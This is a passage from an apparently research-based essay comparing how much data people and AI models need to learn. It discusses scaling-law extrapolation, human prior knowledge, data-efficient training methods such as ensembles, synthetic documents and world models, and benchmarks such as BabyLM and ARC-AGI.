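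Whether size could close the gap also depends on how one counts a person's data. Fifteen trillion tokens is 75,000 times a person's 200 million tokens of language. Cutting the data a model needs by a factor of 55 would leave a gap of about 1,400 times, and cutting it by a factor of 166 would leave about 450. If the person's data is instead counted as 100 billion tokens of sensory input, the gap is 150 times, and the smaller reduction would close most of it and the larger one all of it.

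If each synapse counts as one weight, the brain is about 20 times the size Patel gives for leading models. By the same formula, making a compute-optimal model 20 times larger would cut the data it needs to reach the same loss by only a factor of four or five. A synapse may be worth more than one weight, but however many it is worth, the saving can't exceed that of an infinitely large model. If the formula holds, brain size explains only a small part of the gap between people and a compute-optimal model. Byrnes accepts that people might be efficient because their brains are like enormous language models, but he doesn't believe it, because brains keep learning throughout life and their circuits look nothing like a language model's layers.

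### Why the formula is unreliable for enormous models

All these savings come from applying the formula far outside the range in which anyone has tested it. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted it to models with between 70 million and about 16 billion weights, trained on 5 to 500 billion tokens. The 15 trillion tokens in the example are 30 times the top of that range, and no experiment can approach an infinite number of weights. Hoffmann and colleagues also noticed that the relationship between computation and loss was slightly curved, so projections from small models differed from those based on larger ones.

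The constants are uncertain. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate B at 2,085 with a standard error of 1,293. The original paper rounded its exponents to two decimal places, but they found more precise values, 0.3392 and 0.2849, in comments in its source file. Using these values leaves the compute-optimal saving at 8.5 but raises the saving for the small model from 55 to 78.

The formula also fits worst for very large models trained on very little data, which is the direction of the extrapolation. Besiroglu and colleagues left five runs out of their main fit because the formula didn't fit them. These runs had the fewest tokens per weight, less than 0.4, and some had losses up to 70% higher than other models trained with similar computation. The cause is unclear. A person with 100 trillion synapses who has taken in 200 million tokens of language is a far more extreme case, with one token for every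 500,000 synapses.

*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula, when fitted only to smaller training runs, predicted larger ones less accurately as the difference in computation grew, up to a factor of 50.

Part of the problem may be that the formula adds the effects of size and data separately, an assumption on which Patel's argument relies. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, examined two large sets of training runs and found that increasing both together lowered the loss by more than the separate effects would predict. They propose a formula that allows for this:

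L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

If k is 1, this is the Chinchilla formula. In their main fits, k was between 0.3 and 0.45. On their own runs, the average error for models well beyond the fitted range fell from 5.2% to 0.7%, but on the other set of runs it hardly changed.

The exponent k applies both before and after the model grows, so it cancels out, and the saving from infinite size is still (1 + β/α)^(1/β). But the fitted values of α and β change. With the exponents Videau and colleagues obtained from their two full sets of runs, the saving for a compute-optimal model is about 2.7 times for one set and 7.7 times for the other, compared with about 8 and 14 times under the Chinchilla formula. The better-fitting formula therefore implies that enlarging a compute-optimal model helps even less than Patel supposed. On the original Chinchilla results, however, k was much closer to 1 and the two formulas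 were about equally accurate, so the effect depends on the data and the models.

The savings are rough estimates. If only language is counted, even the highest, 166 times, leaves a gap of hundreds of times, which model size alone probably can't close. Patel concludes that people are on a different scaling curve. That may be true, but the Chinchilla curve describes one kind of network, trained mostly on a single pass through its text, and other training methods can reduce the data it needs.

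### What evolution could pass on

Another explanation for people's efficiency is that evolution has already done most of the training. On this view, hundreds of millions of years of natural selection correspond to pretraining, and a child's experience is a short final stage.

The size of the genome limits how much knowledge a child could inherit. Human DNA contains about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four kinds and so stores 2 bits, which makes 6 billion bits, or 0.75 gigabytes. (Patel gives 3 gigabytes, so the smaller figure strengthens his argument.) A model with 5 trillion weights at one byte each takes up 5,000 gigabytes, more than 6,000 times as much. The genome has only one bit for every 17,000 or so synapses, and it also has to specify the rest of the body, so it can't list how strong each connection should be.

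This rules out inheriting anything like a trained model's weights, but a child could still inherit useful knowledge. A short set of instructions can produce a large, organised structure, and a few general assumptions would take up little space. Two-month-old infants already have a basic notion of objects and expect them to move as connected wholes. A learner that starts with this assumption doesn't have to learn it from millions of images.

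Patel thinks evolution mainly supplied a good learning procedure and good loss functions, which determine what the brain learns to get better at. A procedure can speed up learning without containing any knowledge of the world. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, for example, a player must make many correct moves in a row before scoring any points, so a program that learns only from its score gets almost no feedback. DeepMind's Agent57 also receives a reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, and it beat the standard human score on this game and 56 others. Curiosity of this kind takes little code. Other inherited drives, such as those that make children attend to people, may be harder to reproduce.

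If evolution made people efficient learners by giving them knowledge, a model can make up for its worse start by training on more data, and its learning algorithm may be just as good. If evolution instead gave people a better learning procedure or better rewards, current models lack something that makes learning efficient, which is what Patel claims. The small size of the genome favours the second explanation but isn't conclusive, because even a little inherited knowledge could greatly reduce the data a person needs.

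Patel also argues that evolution can't explain why models still learn slowly after pretraining has given them a good start. An educated person doesn't need 100 teachers to learn a new programming language. A student may do a textbook problem once or twice, while a model may attempt the same task hundreds or thousands of times during reinforcement learning. People can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, but millions of hours of demonstrations haven't enabled robots to do complex, open-ended work.

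The robot arm is a weak example because it works much like the operator's own arm. The other examples apply to learning that changes a model's weights, not to in-context learning, which can need very little data.

### Prior knowledge and unfair comparisons

A broader reply to these calculations is that most of the gap comes from comparing learners in very different circumstances. A person brings years of experience to a new task, while a network in training often starts from random weights. A person also has an enormous brain, whereas developers keep models small enough to run cheaply and have had little reason to use data efficiently while text was plentiful. People who take this view accept that some of the gap is real, but they expect known methods to close most of it, such as having a system practise using its own predictions of how the world will respond. They don't think a new principle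 of learning is needed.

Prior knowledge has the most direct effect on how much data a learner needs. A child who already divides the world into animals and other things can learn the word "zebra" from one example. If each example rules out half of the remaining explanations, a learner needs 20 examples to find the right one among a million, but only 3 if prior knowledge has already narrowed them to 8.

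This calculation also reveals a weakness in the argument. An ideal learner that knows little at the start needs only a little more data, because it can compare every candidate with every example. That would take an impossible amount of computation in any realistic case, and a network instead adjusts its weights a little at a time. A network therefore needs so much data partly because of its learning procedure and partly because it starts with little knowledge.

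In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues measured how much people depend on what they already know. They designed a game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and a monster, picks up a key and opens a door. They changed how things looked or how the ladders worked, but kept the layout and the goal the same. They recruited 120 people online for each version, told them which keyboard keys to use but not the goal, and let each person play only one version.

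| Version of the game | Average time to finish |
|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 minutes |
| Ladders that need an unfamiliar series of key presses | 3.6 minutes |
| Objects drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 minutes |
| Background that looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 minutes |
| Misleading objects, such as spikes drawn as ice cream | 6.1 minutes |
| Every platform and ladder drawn differently | 7.6 minutes |
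| Decoy blocks that hide where the objects are | 7.7 minutes |
| All these visual cues about objects hidden | 20 minutes |

In the hardest version, players moved almost at random and died about 40 times on average, compared with about three in the original. Many said they could finish only by memorising the route. So many gave up that the researchers raised the payment from $1 to $2.25. The 20-minute average may understate the difficulty, because people who gave up would probably have taken longer, and the game had a 30-minute limit.

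Dubey and colleagues trained a reinforcement learning agent on versions of a smaller game to check that the changes hadn't just made the game harder to see. Hiding what objects were, where they were or which surfaces could support the player made no significant difference to the agent. It needed nearly twice as many steps when similar things looked different, probably because its network was designed to treat similar-looking patches of an image alike.

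These results show that people rely heavily on prior knowledge, but the same study suggests that this knowledge doesn't explain the whole gap. In the simplest game, people needed about 3,000 actions to finish and the agent needed about 4 million, or 1,300 times as many. After the researchers removed familiar cues, another group of people needed 6,500 actions and the agent still needed about 4 million, or about 600 times as many. In the hardest version of the larger game, people slowed down about 11-fold. If they slowed down that much in the simplest game, they would still be more than 100 times as efficient as the agent.

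However, even the hardest version left players with a great deal of knowledge. They still expected things to fall downwards and the left arrow key to move the figure left. The researchers also made a version with reversed gravity and scrambled keys, and found it extremely difficult themselves, although they had played an earlier version hundreds of times. Since no experiment can remove everything a person knows, this method can't show how much of the gap would remain if people and machines started with the same knowledge. The agent was also an early one, and later agents need much less practice.

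Prior knowledge can also prevent people from learning. In another small game, Dubey and colleagues placed a princess in view and hid rewards elsewhere. All 30 human players assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### Learning to drive

Patel argues that self-driving cars have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data as a teenager learning to drive, even counting her 16 years of experience along with her 20 hours of practice.

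Sixteen years contain about 93,000 waking hours. Waymo's cars have driven roughly 200 million miles without a driver, which at an average of 30 miles an hour is about 7 million hours, or around 70 times the teenager's experience. Tesla's customers have supervised its system for about 10 billion miles, which at the same speed is about 330 million hours, or 3,600 times her experience. Patel's range therefore fits Tesla's figure but not Waymo's. Neither figure is an exact measure of training data, because companies don't necessarily train on every mile, and Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles. The companies also have to meet a higher standard, since a system that drove like a newly qualified teenager would be hard to sell.

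Network size may explain part of this gap. The network that steers a car has to run on the car's own computer. In one recent generation of Teslas, that computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion weights at 4 bits each. The brain has about 3,000 times as many synapses. If driving follows a scaling law like the one for text, which nobody has established, a network this small would need far more data than a large one to drive equally well.

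Byrnes agrees that comparing 30 hours of practice with a company's entire driving record is unfair. In the comparison he considers fair, any general learning algorithm would get the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, with videos to watch and books to read, and then 30 hours at the wheel with little instruction. He says that no known algorithm would then drive as well as a person, and that if one could, somebody would have used it, because that would be much easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done.

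This reply avoids the objection about prior knowledge, since both learners start driving with comparable experience. But it is an inference from what companies have done, and nobody has run the experiment. A suitable algorithm might exist but cost too much to train, or produce a network too large for a car. Byrnes rejects both possibilities. If he is right, a general learner of this kind doesn't exist yet, but ordinary engineering might still produce one.

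One critic of his view agrees that some ideas are still missing, especially about how a system should learn a reusable model of its surroundings. But the critic thinks there is a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing game-playing algorithm, using more than 1,000 times the memory of Tesla's present car computers, would learn to drive as well as a person. That estimate allows the system about two years of driving experience, so even if it is right, the teenager would still have learned from far less driving practice.

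## Training experiments that draw more learning from the same data

Training experiments can directly measure how much data a new method saves. The experimenters fix the amount of data, change how a model learns from it, and work out how much data the usual method would need to do equally well. If a new method needs 200 million tokens to reach a loss that the usual method reaches with 600 million, it is three times as data-efficient. A large factor may be due to a good new method or to poor tuning of the usual one.

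### Models trained on a child's share of words

BabyLM is a yearly competition to train a language model on no more than 100 million words, roughly what a child has heard by the age of 13. A harder track allows only 10 million. Most of the tests concern language. In one, the model should assign a higher probability to a grammatical sentence than to a nearly identical ungrammatical one. In another, it has to keep track of which items are in which boxes as people move them.

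*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports that the winning models from the first round did better on the competition's tests than Llama 2, which Meta trained on about 2 trillion tokens. The amount of text a child encounters is therefore enough for a model to learn a lot of English grammar. But Llama 2 also learned facts, programming and much else that the competition hardly tests. The teams could reuse their text as often as they liked, and *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) found that performance depended strongly on how much computation they used for training.

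The organisers therefore limited training in the third round to about ten passes over the text. They reasoned that children don't hear the same sentences dozens or hundreds of times, and that unlimited passes favour teams with more computers. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* that the most popular approach was to order the training text, for instance from simple to difficult, but the most effective approaches changed the network or what it learned to predict. One winner was a diffusion model, which fills in missing words across a whole passage instead of writing from left to right. Entries beat the organisers' baselines in the 10-million-word track and in a new track where a larger model gives the learner feedback. More computation no longer reliably led to a better score.

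Training on images as well as text has helped language models less than one might expect if children learn language efficiently because they can see. In 2024, no entry in the track that combined text with images beat the baselines, and such models were still hard to train in 2025. But captioned photographs are a poor substitute for a child's experience, so these results don't settle whether seeing and handling things would help a model learn language.

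The third round also indicates that, with current methods, a model needs far more text than a child hears before it can learn quickly from a prompt. This weakens the case for treating in-context learning as evidence that models already learn efficiently. Some of the competition's tests involve training a model further on each task. The organisers considered putting the questions in a prompt instead, but concluded that models trained on as little text as the competition allows don't develop reliable in-context learning. They cite earlier work suggesting that the necessary circuits develop only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens.

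*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announces a fourth round of BabyLM, with the same two limits on word count and a new track in English, Dutch and Chinese.

### Repetition, regularisation and ensembles

Reusing text is the simplest way to learn more from it. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* found that up to four passes over the same text were almost as good as training on that much new text, but the benefit fell off quickly by about 40 passes. *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) later trained models with 3 billion weights and compared two passes over 200 billion tokens with one pass over 400 billion. The two models averaged 53.6% and 53.7%, respectively, on question-answering tests.

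With too many passes over the same text, a model overfits, memorising details that don't help it predict anything else. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied how to prevent this when text is scarce and computation is plentiful. They used only 200 million tokens of web text, about the amount of language in Patel's estimate for a person. With standard settings, adding passes or making the model larger eventually made predictions worse, and a model with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million.

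Their first remedy was stronger weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. At the learning rate they used for their largest model, the standard setting shrinks weights by 0.01% a step, while the best setting shrank them by 0.32%, about 30 times as much. Under strong decay, a weight stays large only if the training text keeps reinforcing it, which makes it harder for a model to memorise details that appear in one or two documents. Methods that discourage such memorising are called regularisation. With stronger weight decay, performance improved with model size, up to the largest model they tried.

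Their second remedy was an ensemble. They trained several models on the same text, starting each from different random weights, and averaged the models' predictions. Each model seems to pick up somewhat different patterns, so the average is better than any single model's prediction. At large enough sizes, training two half-size models worked better than training one full-size model.

The best single model with strong weight decay was 2.09 times as data-efficient as the best model with standard settings, and an ensemble of five was 3.75 times as efficient. Kim and colleagues project a figure of 5.17 for an ensemble of infinitely many, infinitely large models. Their fitted curves suggest that the advantage would persist with more text, although they tested only up to 1.6 billion tokens and expect the curves to be noisy.

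These data savings require far more computation. The compute-optimal model for 200 million tokens has 10 million weights, by the rule of 20 tokens per weight. The best single model was 140 times that size and was trained on the text eight times, which takes about 1,100 times as much computation. Training five such models for 16 passes each, as the team's rule of thumb for ensembles implies, would take about 11,000 times as much.

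Using the result can take less compute. Kim and colleagues had an ensemble of eight models write new text, then trained a single model, one-eighth the ensemble's total size, on that text and the original. The single model kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage. A model trained on the original text plus text from just one model of its own size also improved, even though the added text contained no information from outside the original collection.

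Kim and colleagues obtained a much larger factor, 17.5, when they trained an existing model with 3 billion weights on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight models trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2% for a single model trained on the full 73 billion tokens with another team's settings. Those settings may explain part of the factor, because in training on the 4 billion tokens, updating the weights after smaller batches of text was enough to raise the average from 30.6% to 34.5%. The model had already learned from trillions of tokens, so the factor is weak evidence of how much data a model needs when it starts from nothing.

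### Writing new documents from old ones

Standard pretraining treats each document separately. If a collection contains both a research paper and a program based on it, the model learns to predict each, but nothing in the training asks it to connect them. Yang and colleagues try to use such connections in three steps:

1. They search the collection for pairs of documents on similar subjects.
2. They train a model to write the second document in each pair when given the first.
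3. They have it write new documents from others in the collection, then train a fresh model on the real and new documents together.

For instance, the model that writes new documents used a web page recommending coffee houses in San Diego to produce an essay on espresso machines and an article comparing the city's coffee with New York's. Yang and colleagues suggest that this model has to infer what idea two documents share, which ordinary pretraining never requires.

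*Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining* tested this with a model of 3 billion weights and 10 billion tokens of real text. A baseline model made 20 passes over that text. A second model trained on the same total number of tokens, but 75 billion of them came from newly written documents. A third trained on 200 billion tokens of real text without repeating any, to show how much 20 times more data would help. Average accuracy on question answering was 47.7% for the baseline, 50.0% with the new documents and 53.2% with the extra real text. The new documents therefore provided 42% of the benefit of the extra real text. In a larger experiment, with 50 billion tokens of real text, they provided 48%. The later conference version of the paper, which adds a model with 6 billion weights, reports up to 60%.

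If accuracy rises with the logarithm of the amount of data, as it often does, getting 42% of the benefit of a 20-fold increase is equivalent to having 20^0.42, or about 3.5, times as much data. Getting 60% of the benefit is equivalent to having about six times as much, which is only 30% of the full 20-fold amount.

The comparison also leaves out some of the computation the new method requires. The models trained on equal numbers of tokens, but the new method first needs a pretrained model to turn into the writer, which must then produce billions of tokens. If the developer has no suitable model, this could roughly double the total computation. Spending that computation on a model twice the size, without new documents, raised accuracy by 2.7 points, slightly more than the 2.3 points from the new documents. An automatic check also found factual errors in 15% of the writer's documents in the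 smaller experiment and 9% in the larger one, compared with 2% of real documents.

### Training on patterns before words

Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, begin training with sequences generated by cellular automata, which contain no language. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all change at once, each according to a rule about its neighbours. Here the grid is 12 cells by 12, each cell has one of ten states, and the rule is a small neural network with random weights. Every sequence uses a new rule, so a model has to infer the rule from earlier steps to predict what the grid will do next.

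Lee and colleagues discard grid sequences that a standard file-compression program can shrink by half or more, as too simple. They train a model on 164 million tokens from the rest, keep most of its weights, and then pretrain it on ordinary text. In models with 400 million to 3 billion weights, this early training improved predictions of web text, mathematics and code. Ordinary models needed 1.3 to 1.6 times as many tokens to reach the same loss, even when the grid sequences were counted in the other models' totals. At the top of that range, a run that would have taken 98 billion tokens took about 61 billion.

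More surprisingly, models that started with the grids did better than models that started with ten times as much ordinary web text (1.6 billion tokens). Most of the benefit was in the attention layers, which let a model draw on earlier parts of its input. That fits the idea that the model had practised inferring a hidden rule from context, which is also useful for language.

The effect on reasoning was less consistent. The share of school mathematics problems that a model solved at least once in 32 attempts rose only from 36.6% to 37.9%, and an improvement in programming was too small to distinguish from chance. On a broader collection of reasoning tasks, the share solved within four attempts rose from 25.9% to 36.5%.

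The gain in efficiency is small, but the method adds almost no overhead and reduces both the data and the computation needed. The result also gives some support to the idea that a small genome could pass on a useful prior, since these models acquired one from random grids generated by a few lines of code.

### Practising inside a learned model of the world

The methods so far reduce the text a model needs. For learning to act, the largest savings come from model-based reinforcement learning. A robot arm learning to slide a cup to a mark on a table could use it as follows:

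1. The arm makes 1,000 pushes and records the cup's starting position, the push and the result.
2. A network learns from these records to predict where a given push will send the cup. This network is the world model.
3. From each recorded starting position, the system tries 50 other pushes inside the world model and learns to favour those that end near the mark.
4. The arm tries what it has learned on the real cup, adds the results to its records and repeats the process.

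The arm has made 1,000 real pushes but has learned from another 50,000 imagined ones. Some systems also use the world model to plan, comparing the predicted results of several actions before taking one. But prediction errors build up. If each predicted step has a 1% chance of being wrong, a sequence of 100 steps has only a 37% chance of being entirely right.

EfficientZero V2, published in 2024, plans and practises in this way. It also uses its latest world model to learn more from old experience. Its designers tested it on 26 Atari games, with about two hours of play on each. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human reference player scores 1, its mean score was 2.43 and its median was 1.29. An earlier version had roughly matched a deep Q network, the kind of program in Byrnes's *Breakout* example, with one five-hundredth of the play.

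Despite its average score, EfficientZero V2 failed completely at some games, and it beat the human score on only 15 of the 26. In *Asterix*, it scored about 62,000 points to the human player's 8,500, but in *Private Eye* it scored 100 to about 70,000. It did worst at games that require a lot of exploration before any points appear, where people have prior knowledge to guide them. Tsividis and co-authors (2021) wrote assumptions about objects, physics and goals into a program's world model by hand, and the program learned simple games with almost as little play as people need. EfficientZero V2's failures may therefore come more from missing prior knowledge than from a poor way of learning.

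Dreamer 4, which Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap presented in 2025, learned to find diamonds in *Minecraft* without playing the game during training. Finding one takes thousands of correct actions in sequence. The system first learned a world model from 2,500 hours of video of people playing, along with their key presses and mouse movements, then practised entirely inside that model. It did better than earlier agents that learned by imitating 100 times as much play. When only 100 of the 2,500 hours included key presses and mouse movements, the world model still learned most of what it needed about the effects of actions. However, the agent got a diamond in fewer than 1% of its attempts, and 2,500 hours is about five months of a person's waking life.

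Byrnes objects that these systems need less contact with the world but not less practice. AlphaZero learned from about 40 million games against itself. If someone showed that the program could learn the rules from 100 real games and simulate the rest, Byrnes would find that interesting but would still want to know about the 40 million. He adds that a person who replays a chess game in her mind takes in little else meanwhile, so imagined practice replaces other experience rather than adding to it. He says the same of repeated passes over text. In his view, such tricks help an engineer with little data but don't show that machines learn as efficiently as brains.

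The brain might also run simulations unconsciously and much faster than real time, which would give people a lot of hidden practice too. Byrnes doesn't find this plausible, and nobody has measured it. But his distinction matters less for AGI than for comparing brains and machines. A system that has to learn one firm's accounts from 20 examples can generate a million more if it has the computing power. The practical difficulty is making those examples accurate.

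That is also the main obstacle to using this method with language models. Their reinforcement learning mostly uses real attempts, such as writing a program and running its tests, because the tests cost less than an accurate simulation would. A world model would help more with slow or expensive tasks, such as negotiating a contract, but it would have to predict the other side's responses. Developers have simulated users for training in a few narrow areas. Nobody has yet demonstrated a world model that covers everything a language model might be asked to do.

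### Reinforcement learning from a single problem

Language models sometimes learn a lot from very few practice problems. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang and co-authors (2025) trained a small mathematics model from Alibaba on a single problem. Its score on a standard set of 500 problems rose from 36.0% to 73.6%. Training it on about 1,200 problems instead did no better.

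Training on one problem is efficient only if one counts distinct problems, since the model attempted that problem hundreds of thousands of times. Most of the improvement came from learning to present answers in the expected form, and the remaining gain was 8.6 points. One problem can't contain the algebra and geometry needed to solve hundreds of others, so the model must have learned nearly all of it earlier.

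*Spurious Rewards* (2025), by Shao and co-authors, gives another reason to think so. They rewarded a larger model from the same family at random, and its score on the same test still rose by about 21 points, compared with about 29 when they rewarded correct answers. Random rewards did little for Meta's Llama models or the Allen Institute's OLMo models. The training seems to have made the Alibaba model use a method it already had and the others lacked.

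Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning ever does more than this. Yue and co-authors (2025) found that, given enough attempts, models could solve at least as many problems before reinforcement learning as after it. *ProRL* (2025) reports that longer training on more varied tasks let a model solve problems it had previously failed no matter how many times it tried. Either way, the single-problem result is poor evidence that models can learn something new from one example, but it does suggest that some apparent gaps in ability are failures to use what a model has already learned, similar to the gap between knowing and doing.

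### Writing experience into the weights

All these methods produce a model that stops learning when its developer releases it. Continuing to adjust the weights as new information arrives damages what the model has already learned, because the same weights store many things. Researchers call this damage catastrophic forgetting.

Lin and co-authors (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, measured forgetting by teaching a model new facts and then asking it unrelated general-knowledge questions. The model's score on those questions fell by 89% when they adjusted all the weights, and by 71% when they used a common method that trains only a small set of added weights. Their own method gives the network a large bank of memory slots, and each piece of text uses only a few of them. They update only the slots that the new facts use much more than ordinary text does. With this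 method, the model learned the new facts equally well, and its score on the general-knowledge questions fell by 11%.

That is a large improvement, but an 11% drop is still a lot for a system that learns every day. If each round lowered the score by the same proportion, ten rounds would leave only 31% of the original score. The experiment also tested isolated facts, which are easier to keep separate than a new way of thinking about a subject.

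In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Zweiger and co-authors had a model write its own study notes on a passage and then trained it on them. They used reinforcement learning to reward notes that led to better answers. Without the passage in front of it, the model answered 47.0% of questions correctly, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage itself. But as it studied more passages, it got worse at questions about earlier ones. The method was also slow, because testing each set of notes required a separate round of training.

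*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld et al., 2026) uses a model's ability to learn from its prompt to train the model. One copy of the model has a worked example in its prompt. A second copy attempts the task without the example, then adjusts its weights to match what the first would have written. Because the second copy learns from its own attempts, its weights change less than they would if it imitated someone else's answers. A single model learned several skills in sequence this way without losing the earlier ones. However, the second copy can learn only what the first can already do with an example in its prompt.

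These experiments test tens to thousands of facts, or a handful of skills, which is far short of the 20-year career in Byrnes's example, where each new idea builds on earlier ones. But they do show that how much a neural network forgets depends heavily on which weights change and what the model learns from.

### How much of the gap these methods could close

The table compares the savings in data. The factors have different baselines, so a larger one doesn't necessarily mean a better method.

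| Method | Factor gained | Largest test | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four passes over the same text | Up to about 4 | Models with up to 9 billion weights | None compared with training on that much new text |
| Strong weight decay | 2.09 | 1.4 billion weights, 200 million tokens | About 1,100 times a compute-optimal single pass |
| Ensemble of five models | 3.75 | Five models of 1.4 billion weights, 200 million tokens | About 11,000 times a compute-optimal single pass |
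| Ensemble for further training in mathematics | 17.5, against another team's settings | Eight models of 3 billion weights, 4 billion tokens | Eight models, each making repeated passes |
| New documents written from old ones | About 3.5 to 6, estimated from accuracy | 3 billion weights, 50 billion tokens, with a 6-billion-weight model added later | Up to about double |
| Cellular automata before text | 1.3 to 1.6 | 3 billion weights, 98 billion tokens | Less than ordinary training |
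| EfficientZero | About 500, against a deep Q network | 26 Atari games | Planning before each move and repeated study of old play |
| Dreamer 4 | About 100, against earlier *Minecraft* agents | 2,500 hours of recorded play | Training a video model and practising inside it |
| Reinforcement learning on one problem | About 1,200, counting distinct problems | 1.5 billion weights | Hundreds of thousands of attempts at one problem |
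| Sparse memory updates | No saving in data, but 11% forgetting instead of 89% | 1.3 billion weights | Little |

For language, the gap to close is a factor of about 100,000 for a model trained on 20 trillion tokens. If the methods for text combined perfectly, repetition would contribute a factor of 4, an ideal ensemble 5.17, new documents 6 and cellular automata 1.6. Together they would give a factor of about 200, leaving a gap of about 500 times. The true total is probably lower, because the methods are likely to overlap. For example, Kim and colleagues cite a theory that a model trained on another model's output in effect combines what both have learned, much as an ensemble does. If so, ensembles and newly written documents would provide some of the same benefit.

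If a person's sensory experience also counts as data, the gap is only a few hundredfold, and the same generous total for these gains would nearly close it. The conclusion therefore depends more on how we count what a child sees than on the exact size of any of these gains.

In games, the gains are closer to what agents would need to learn as efficiently as people. In the simplest game Dubey and colleagues tested, an early agent needed about 1,300 times as many actions as people did. A 500-fold reduction would bring that ratio below 3, but nobody has tried EfficientZero on that game, and its failures suggest the reduction would be smaller wherever exploration is difficult.

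All these methods are ordinary engineering in the sense used here, so they count against the view that such engineering can't make models learn from less data. But the computation they take limits where developers can use them. No developer could train on trillions of tokens with 11,000 times the compute of a compute-optimal run. A small firm's records, though, might come to a few million tokens, and a developer could use far more compute on each one. Learning from little data would be most valuable in cases like this, and the model would already have had ordinary pretraining.

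## Benchmarks of learning an unfamiliar task from few examples

Benchmarks of unfamiliar tasks measure how quickly a trained model learns something new. A firm that wants a model to learn its accounts from 20 examples needs to know this, and has little reason to care how many tokens the model was pretrained on. The benchmarks ignore how much training the model needed, so a model trained on 40 trillion tokens gets a perfect score if it can then work out a new rule from two examples. High scores therefore count against the claim that trained models can't learn quickly, but they don't narrow the gap in training data between models and people.

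The ARC-AGI series is the best known of these benchmarks. Chollet published the first in 2019, alongside his definition of intelligence as efficient learning. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, now runs the series.

### Puzzles with coloured grids

An ARC-AGI task consists of a few pairs of grids, each with up to 30 rows and 30 columns of coloured cells. The same rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. People see colours, while language models usually receive a digit for each colour. Here is a much smaller puzzle of the same kind, in which 0 is an empty cell:

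```
            Input     Output

Example 1   0 4 0     0 0 0
            0 0 0     0 0 0
            0 0 0     0 4 0

Example 2   0 0 0     0 0 0
            2 0 0     0 0 0
            0 0 0     2 0 0

New grid    0 0 7       ?
            5 0 7
            0 0 0
```

The first example fits several rules. The coloured cell might drop to the bottom, or the whole grid might flip upside down. Flipping would leave the 2 in the second example where it was, so only dropping fits both examples. In the new grid, two 7s share a column. If coloured cells are solid, the lower 7 lands on the bottom row and the upper one rests on top of it, so the answer is an empty top row, followed by 0 0 7 and 5 0 7. Neither example contains a stack, so the test-taker has to supply the idea that solid objects can't overlap.

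Each ARC task has its own rule and the official test tasks are private, so a system can't pass by memorising answers. In 2020, the winner of the first ARC contest solved about 20% of the private tasks with a program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024, a contest entry reached 53.5% using test-time training, which adjusts a model's weights on a task's own examples before it answers. Language models made little progress until developers trained them to reason at length before answering. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that models that answered without such reasoning still did poorly on the original puzzles in March 2026, so pretraining on more text had not been enough.

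ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps the original format, but its tasks require several steps of reasoning. People average about five minutes per task, compared with 30 seconds on the original. OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0% in May 2025, and the winner of that year's contest scored 24%. According to ARC Prize's *Results*, GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% in July 2026 and GPT-6.2 scored 95.8% in November.

### Games without instructions

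ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with simple video games. The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. On each turn, depending on the game, the player can press one of up to five keys, click on a cell or undo the last move. The prompt tells a model that it is playing a game and should win, but the model has to play to find out what the keys do and what counts as winning.

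The games contain no letters, numbers or recognisable pictures, and their designers tried to make each one unlike the others. They considered two games probably too similar if one program could play both and be at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. Later levels combine ideas from earlier ones, and the designers checked that random play would almost never complete them.

Ten people tried each game, and the designers kept only games that at least two of them finished. ARC Prize's statement that people can solve 100% of the games means only that each game passed this test, so a typical person may not be able to finish them all.

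The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people:

level score = (human baseline ÷ model's actions)²

The baseline is roughly the median number of actions among people who completed the level on their first try. If the baseline is 10 actions, a model that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 50 scores 4%. ARC Prize stops a model that exceeds five times the baseline. Later levels count for more, so in a five-level game the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the last 5/15.

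Suppose a model matches the baseline on the first level of a five-level game, needs twice as many actions on the next two and then gets stuck. It scores (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.25) ÷ 15, or 15%, although it completed three levels. A model earns a small bonus on a level for beating the baseline, but it can't score more than 100% on a game.

*ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on the previous contest, expressed the hope that this rule would allow the first formal comparison of how efficiently people and AI systems learn. But the rule measures only one kind of efficiency. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that the rule does not penalize a model for thinking or running software between moves. A model could consider thousands of plans before pressing a key, and only the key press would count.

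The table gives the main scores on the semi-private games, a set of 55 that ARC Prize uses to test companies' models.

| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Not compared here | 0.50% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 95.0% | 62.7% |
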